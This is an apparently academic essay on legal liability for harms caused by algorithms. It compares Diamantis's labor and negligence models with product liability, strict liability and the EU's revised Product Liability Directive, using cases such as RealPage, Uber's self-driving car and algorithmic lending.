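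A reward function explicitly designed to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal such as maximizing user engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence when the system produces harmful content. Mukherjee and Chang judge the safeguards by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a filter against spoofing would cost the trading firm $200,000 and remove a 10% chance of a $5 million loss to other traders, the firm should have installed it, because the expected loss is $500,000.

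The firm's goal is less revealing, because an honest trading program and a spoofing program can have the same reward function, which is to make money. They differ in what they learned, which the engineers did not choose. The firm would be worse off if the logs had shown the program predicting that the large orders would move the price and never be filled, because Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing the risks its own system identified. That rule gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs. Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require record-keeping for high-risk systems.

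Mukherjee and Chang's best example of a goal that reveals intent is RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, alleging that its software used confidential data on leases and occupancy supplied by competing landlords to recommend inflated rents, and that the company discouraged landlords from overriding the recommendations. A federal court allowed a related private class action to proceed, and in October 2025 the plaintiffs won preliminary approval of settlements of about $142 million with dozens of landlords, according to Mukherjee and Chang. The software's design is plainly useful evidence in such a case, but the plaintiffs could look for an agreement among humans, because people at the landlords' companies had chosen to share their data and use the software.

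Mukherjee and Chang would hold nobody at fault if neither a reasonable developer nor the system itself could have predicted the behavior. They also compare AI to an "innocent agent", someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime, like a courier who delivers a poisoned gift. That comparison requires a guilty person, such as the sender of the gift. Their proposal is therefore a good way to uncover hidden human fault, but it offers no substitute when there is none, so it leaves those cases open.

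### A negligence standard for algorithms

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) later proposed a standard for accidents that does not require the algorithm to have a mind. Negligence normally means falling short of how a reasonable person would have behaved, but he thinks this sets too low a bar for AI, which can and should outperform humans at many tasks. Comparing an algorithm only with other algorithms is often impossible because there are too few comparable ones. He therefore treats an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct.

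Suppose humans drive 900 million miles a year and have 2 accidents per million miles, while other AI systems drive 100 million miles and have 1 accident per million. That makes 1,800 human accidents and 100 AI accidents in a billion miles, so the average, which sets the bar, is 1.9 per million. A new system with 1.5 accidents per million passes. Some years later, humans drive 100 million miles and other AI systems drive 900 million, at the same accident rates. There are now 200 human accidents and 900 AI accidents, which lowers the bar to 1.1. The new system now fails, although its driving has not changed. Including the system's own miles in the average would move the bar closer to 1.5 but would not change whether the system passes.

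Diamantis sees the moving bar as an advantage because it requires more of AI as the technology improves and spreads. He also claims that the standard encourages firms to release all and only the algorithms that make us safer overall. The example shows that whether this is true depends on whether the new system replaces human drivers or other AI. In the later period, replacing 10 million miles of human driving would reduce the expected accidents from 20 to 15, yet the system would be negligent. In the earlier period, replacing 10 million miles driven by other AI would increase them from 10 to 15, and the system would pass. Diamantis could reply that a firm should not offer a system with 1.5 accidents per million miles when safer ones exist, but then the standard rewards keeping up with the best technology, which is not always the same as making the roads safer today.

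An accident rate is also an awkward way to decide an individual lawsuit. A system that beats the bar may still hit someone in a situation where a simple precaution would have saved her. In the later period, this system has 15 accidents for every 11 that a system just meeting the bar would have had, so a victim may struggle to prove that the excess risk caused her accident. Courts would also have to decide which driving counts as the same type of conduct, since a car on quiet suburban roads should have fewer accidents than one in a city center.

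The standard is almost no help in proving crimes of intent. A trading program that spoofs less often than the average trader is still spoofing. One that spoofs more often may show that its owner was careless, but not that the owner intended to cancel orders. Recklessness is a partial exception. If Uber had known that its cars hit people far more often than other drivers did and had kept them on the road, the accident rate would have helped to prove reckless disregard. But the prosecutor would have had to prove that Uber knew the rate, which under present law means finding someone at Uber who knew it.

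## How does the model differ from product liability and strict liability?

Proving fault is often the hardest part of a case about an algorithm, and some existing rules let a victim win without proving fault. Under product liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, often even if it took every possible care. Under general strict liability, whoever carries on an activity the rule covers pays for the harm it causes, even if no product was defective. American courts mostly reserve that rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for some animals. Respondeat superior is strict in a narrower sense, because the employer pays even if it was not at fault itself, but only if an employee did wrong.

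Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist. If the brakes failed because of a manufacturing defect, the van's maker is liable. If the driver was texting, her employer is liable, even if it trained her well. If the brakes worked and the driver was careful, the cyclist could recover only under a general strict liability rule for driving, which American tort law doesn't have.

The labor model treats the algorithm like a human employee. It is strict toward the company, which would have to pay however carefully it had tested the algorithm. But the victim would still have to show that the algorithm did something that would have been wrong for a human employee. The 2021 proposal is less strict because it also requires proof that the company itself was at fault.

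| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Who can sue | Does it cover crimes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Makers and sellers of the product | A defect caused the injury | In most states, anyone the defect injures | No |
| General strict liability | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity caused the harm | Anyone it harms | Rarely |
| Respondeat superior | The employer | An employee did wrong on the job | Anyone the employee wrongs | Yes |
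| Labor model | A company that controls and benefits from the algorithm | The algorithm did what would be wrong for an employee | Anyone the algorithm harms in that way | Yes |

### Software that nobody sells

Diamantis argues that product liability leaves part of the gap open, even though it doesn't require a guilty employee, because many harmful algorithms are not products. He defines products as things a company distributes commercially for use or consumption. The software in a self-driving car that consumers can buy probably fits this definition, but a hedge fund's trading program or a bank's lending program does not if the firm built it for itself. Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) explains that product liability falls on the seller, the manufacturer, the distributor and anyone else in the distribution chain. An in-house program has no such chain. The software in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg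 is another example, since Uber was testing it and had developed it for its own use.

This objection still largely holds in American law. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, examines liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. He too lists internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model, as a limit on the scope of product liability. But many businesses buy or rent their software, as Workday's customers do. In those cases, the vendor has distributed something commercially, and the dispute is instead about whether an online service counts as a product.

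### Can bystanders sue?

Diamantis also argues that product liability generally protects only a product's users and consumers, though he notes that some states let bystanders sue. On that view, product liability could not help the families of Herzberg, a pedestrian, or Wanda Holbrook, who worked for the company that used the robot.

That account of American law was inaccurate even in 2021. Diamantis relies on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law whose drafters expressed no opinion about bystanders. In 1969 the California Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* that people in another car could sue the maker of a defective car that hit them. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can at least choose and inspect what they buy. Most states later agreed. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes sellers liable for harm to "persons",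 whether or not they used the product.

Both deaths happened in states that let bystanders recover. An Arizona appeals court extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1970. Michigan's supreme court had let a bystander sue over an exploding shotgun in 1965, though on a theory of implied warranty. Holbrook may not have been a bystander, because the 1965 Restatement counts a buyer's employee who is repairing a product as a user. In the Tesla Autopilot case, the car hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, and the jury found Tesla partly responsible on product liability claims.

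Courts have expanded product liability before. According to an article in Lawfare, they once rejected most claims by people who had no contract with the seller, until *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) allowed injured users to sue a manufacturer for negligence without such a contract.

The kind of harm limits product liability claims more than the identity of the victim does. Product liability mostly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property. Someone who was denied a loan, overpaid because pricing algorithms colluded, or traded at a manipulated share price has lost only money, and courts generally won't compensate that loss under product liability.

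### Apps as products

Since 2021, American courts have become more willing to let people sue over algorithms. According to Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, they used to dismiss such cases early because the Communications Decency Act or the First Amendment protected the company, or because they did not think an algorithm was a product. In 2024 a federal appeals court partly revived a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who attempted a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly promoted to her. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so the act's protection for other people's posts did not apply. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed.

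Henson describes these trends as nascent, and a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss still has to prove the case. The rulings weaken the "not a product" objection for software that a company offers to the public, but they don't make a bank's private program a product.

Product liability is also less strict than Diamantis suggests by calling "strict imbalance" its defining feature. That description fits manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its maker's design. For design defects, many American courts use a "risk-utility" test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes this test as more like negligence. The victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

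Most complaints about algorithms seem to be about design, since every copy of a program has the same flaw. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would restore strict liability for one common cause of bad behavior. Courts would then have to decide whether poor data is a departure from the design or part of it. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, thinks product liability can handle systems that keep learning. She takes medical products as her model because federal regulation and lawsuits inform each other in that field.

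### Europe's new directive

The European Union has gone further than American courts. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

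The directive defines manufacturers to include companies that develop a product for their own use. A European factory that wrote its own robot software could therefore be liable to someone the robot injured, even though it never sold the software. For physical injuries in Europe, this greatly weakens Diamantis's objection about in-house software.

The directive does not help with most of his other examples. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault in other kinds of cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

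The directive is also purely civil, like American product liability. Diamantis thinks the law needs criminal penalties to condemn the worst violations, and the recent changes to product law do not meet that need.

### Why not make companies pay for everything?

A simpler rule would make companies pay for all the harm their algorithms cause. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), argues for strict liability for AI accidents by comparing AI to an agent and applying respondeat superior. Diamantis starts from the same doctrine but rejects general strict liability.

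Diamantis argues that strict liability would deter innovation and put American companies behind foreign competitors. In a 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he adds that AI might then come from countries unfriendly to American interests. He does little to demonstrate this effect. Ramakrishnan has a better argument for negligence, which is that it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

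Suppose delivery robots earn a company $4 million a year and give everyone else $6 million in benefits, but cause $5 million in accidents that no reasonable precaution by the company would prevent. Society gains $5 million overall. Under strict liability, the company would lose $1 million and stop using the robots. Under a negligence rule, it would pay nothing and keep using them, and the victims would bear the $5 million.

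The labor model falls in between. If $3 million of the accidents involved conduct that would be careless in a human courier, the company would pay $3 million, keep $1 million and continue. If its safety record were slightly worse, it would stop under the labor model too. So the labor model can also deter useful innovation, though less often than general strict liability.

Diamantis's own reasons for compensating victims point toward a stricter rule. In 2020 he described algorithmic injuries as externalities, meaning costs that a company imposes on others and has too little reason to reduce unless the law makes it pay. The same is true of the $2 million in accident costs that victims bear under the labor model. They would bear more under his later negligence standard. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview, he accepts that a company would owe nothing if its self-driving car malfunctioned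 and killed someone, provided the car's overall record beat the safety baseline. Product liability might well compensate that victim's family.

Others share his reluctance. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability, which now covers people who use dynamite or tame lions, to all AI. It acknowledges that the idea is tempting because it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent or to prove that a neural network is defective.

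Diamantis also thinks strict liability is a poor fit for criminal law, because it would convict companies that did nothing blameworthy. He is right, but the same result is hard to avoid under the labor model. If the law treated an algorithm "just as if" it were an employee, the unfairness he already sees in respondeat superior would extend to software.

Diamantis's remaining objection is that a strict liability rule must still determine which company an algorithm belongs to. Every liability rule has to do that, and a legislature could use his beneficial-control account to identify the company and then make it strictly liable. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, proposes vicarious liability by statute for AI in commercial settings. A statute could name the responsible business directly, but it would lose the advantage of a change that judges can make without legislation.

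### A bank's lending algorithm

Suppose a bank's engineers build a program to score loan applications. The program learns from past loans that people in certain neighborhoods repay less often, and it turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and debts. Nobody at the bank intended this or knew about it.

Product liability would not help a rejected loan applicant, because the bank never sold the program and a refused loan is not a physical injury. If the bank had bought the program from a vendor, there would have been a sale, but still no physical injury.

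General strict liability is hard to apply to loan refusals. Every refusal leaves the applicant worse off, but nobody thinks a bank should compensate people who could not have repaid. Lawmakers would have to define which refusals count as harm, which would amount to writing a law against discrimination.

Under ordinary respondeat superior, the applicant would lose wherever the law requires a purpose to discriminate, because no employee had one. The labor model would have the court imagine a loan officer in the program's place. If she turned down Black applicants at that rate, a jury might infer that she meant to discriminate. But the result depends on which loan officer the court imagines, because one who relied on the neighborhood data in good faith would not have discriminated intentionally.

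The applicant may not need any of these rules. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. She would have to show that the bank's program caused the racial disparity, but not that anyone intended it. The bank could respond that the program served a legitimate business need. State authorities have also acted against lenders. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state accused it of failing to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects.

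This protection may be shrinking. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of lending. If fewer borrowers can sue without proving intent, more will fall into the gap Diamantis describes.

### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that tort law can handle many AI harms with little change. Without knowing how a program reached its decision, a court can still ask whether the company behaved reasonably or the design was defective. Abraham and Sharkey reject any single rule for all AI, whether that rule treats AI as a product or a service or gives it immunity. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a rule set by statute, depending on the use and the harm. They accept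 that this goes against centuries of movement toward more uniform standards, and they leave open whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like one technology.

This is a serious challenge to Diamantis, who sees it as an advantage that his labor model covers every recognized kind of algorithmic injury. Someone hurt by a self-driving car or defamed by a chatbot may have a good claim without that model. But the standards that Abraham and Sharkey rely on work where liability does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Spoofing, insider trading and intentional discrimination remain difficult because liability for them depends on intent. The labor model would add most in those cases, if courts could agree on what an algorithm's intent is.

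Ramakrishnan offers a way to avoid that question in civil cases. If a model's behavior is closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, he would let the victim take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries from such behavior. Someone cheated by an AI agent could then win damages from its developer without showing what the agent intended. This would not help prosecutors or victims suing a business that only used the model.

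### Criteria for a better rule

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) argues that a rule making one party liable for what an algorithm does should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and promote programming values such as explainability. He concludes that most available models fail, but he hopes their failures will help in finding a better one. His abstract does not identify the models that fail or indicate whether his own labor model is among them.

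By these criteria, the labor model does best on adoption, since it needs no new statute. It would give many victims someone to sue, though its outcomes in cases about intent are hard to predict. It does worst on explainability. A company that pays for the harm its program causes has some reason to want a program it can understand, since that makes harm easier to prevent. But if a court will search the program's records for signs of intent, the company may prefer a program whose decisions nobody can explain.

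Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about tort liability in general. He thinks it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their most advanced models. He doesn't believe better liability rules can solve this problem, and he wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are looking for those risks before anyone gets hurt.
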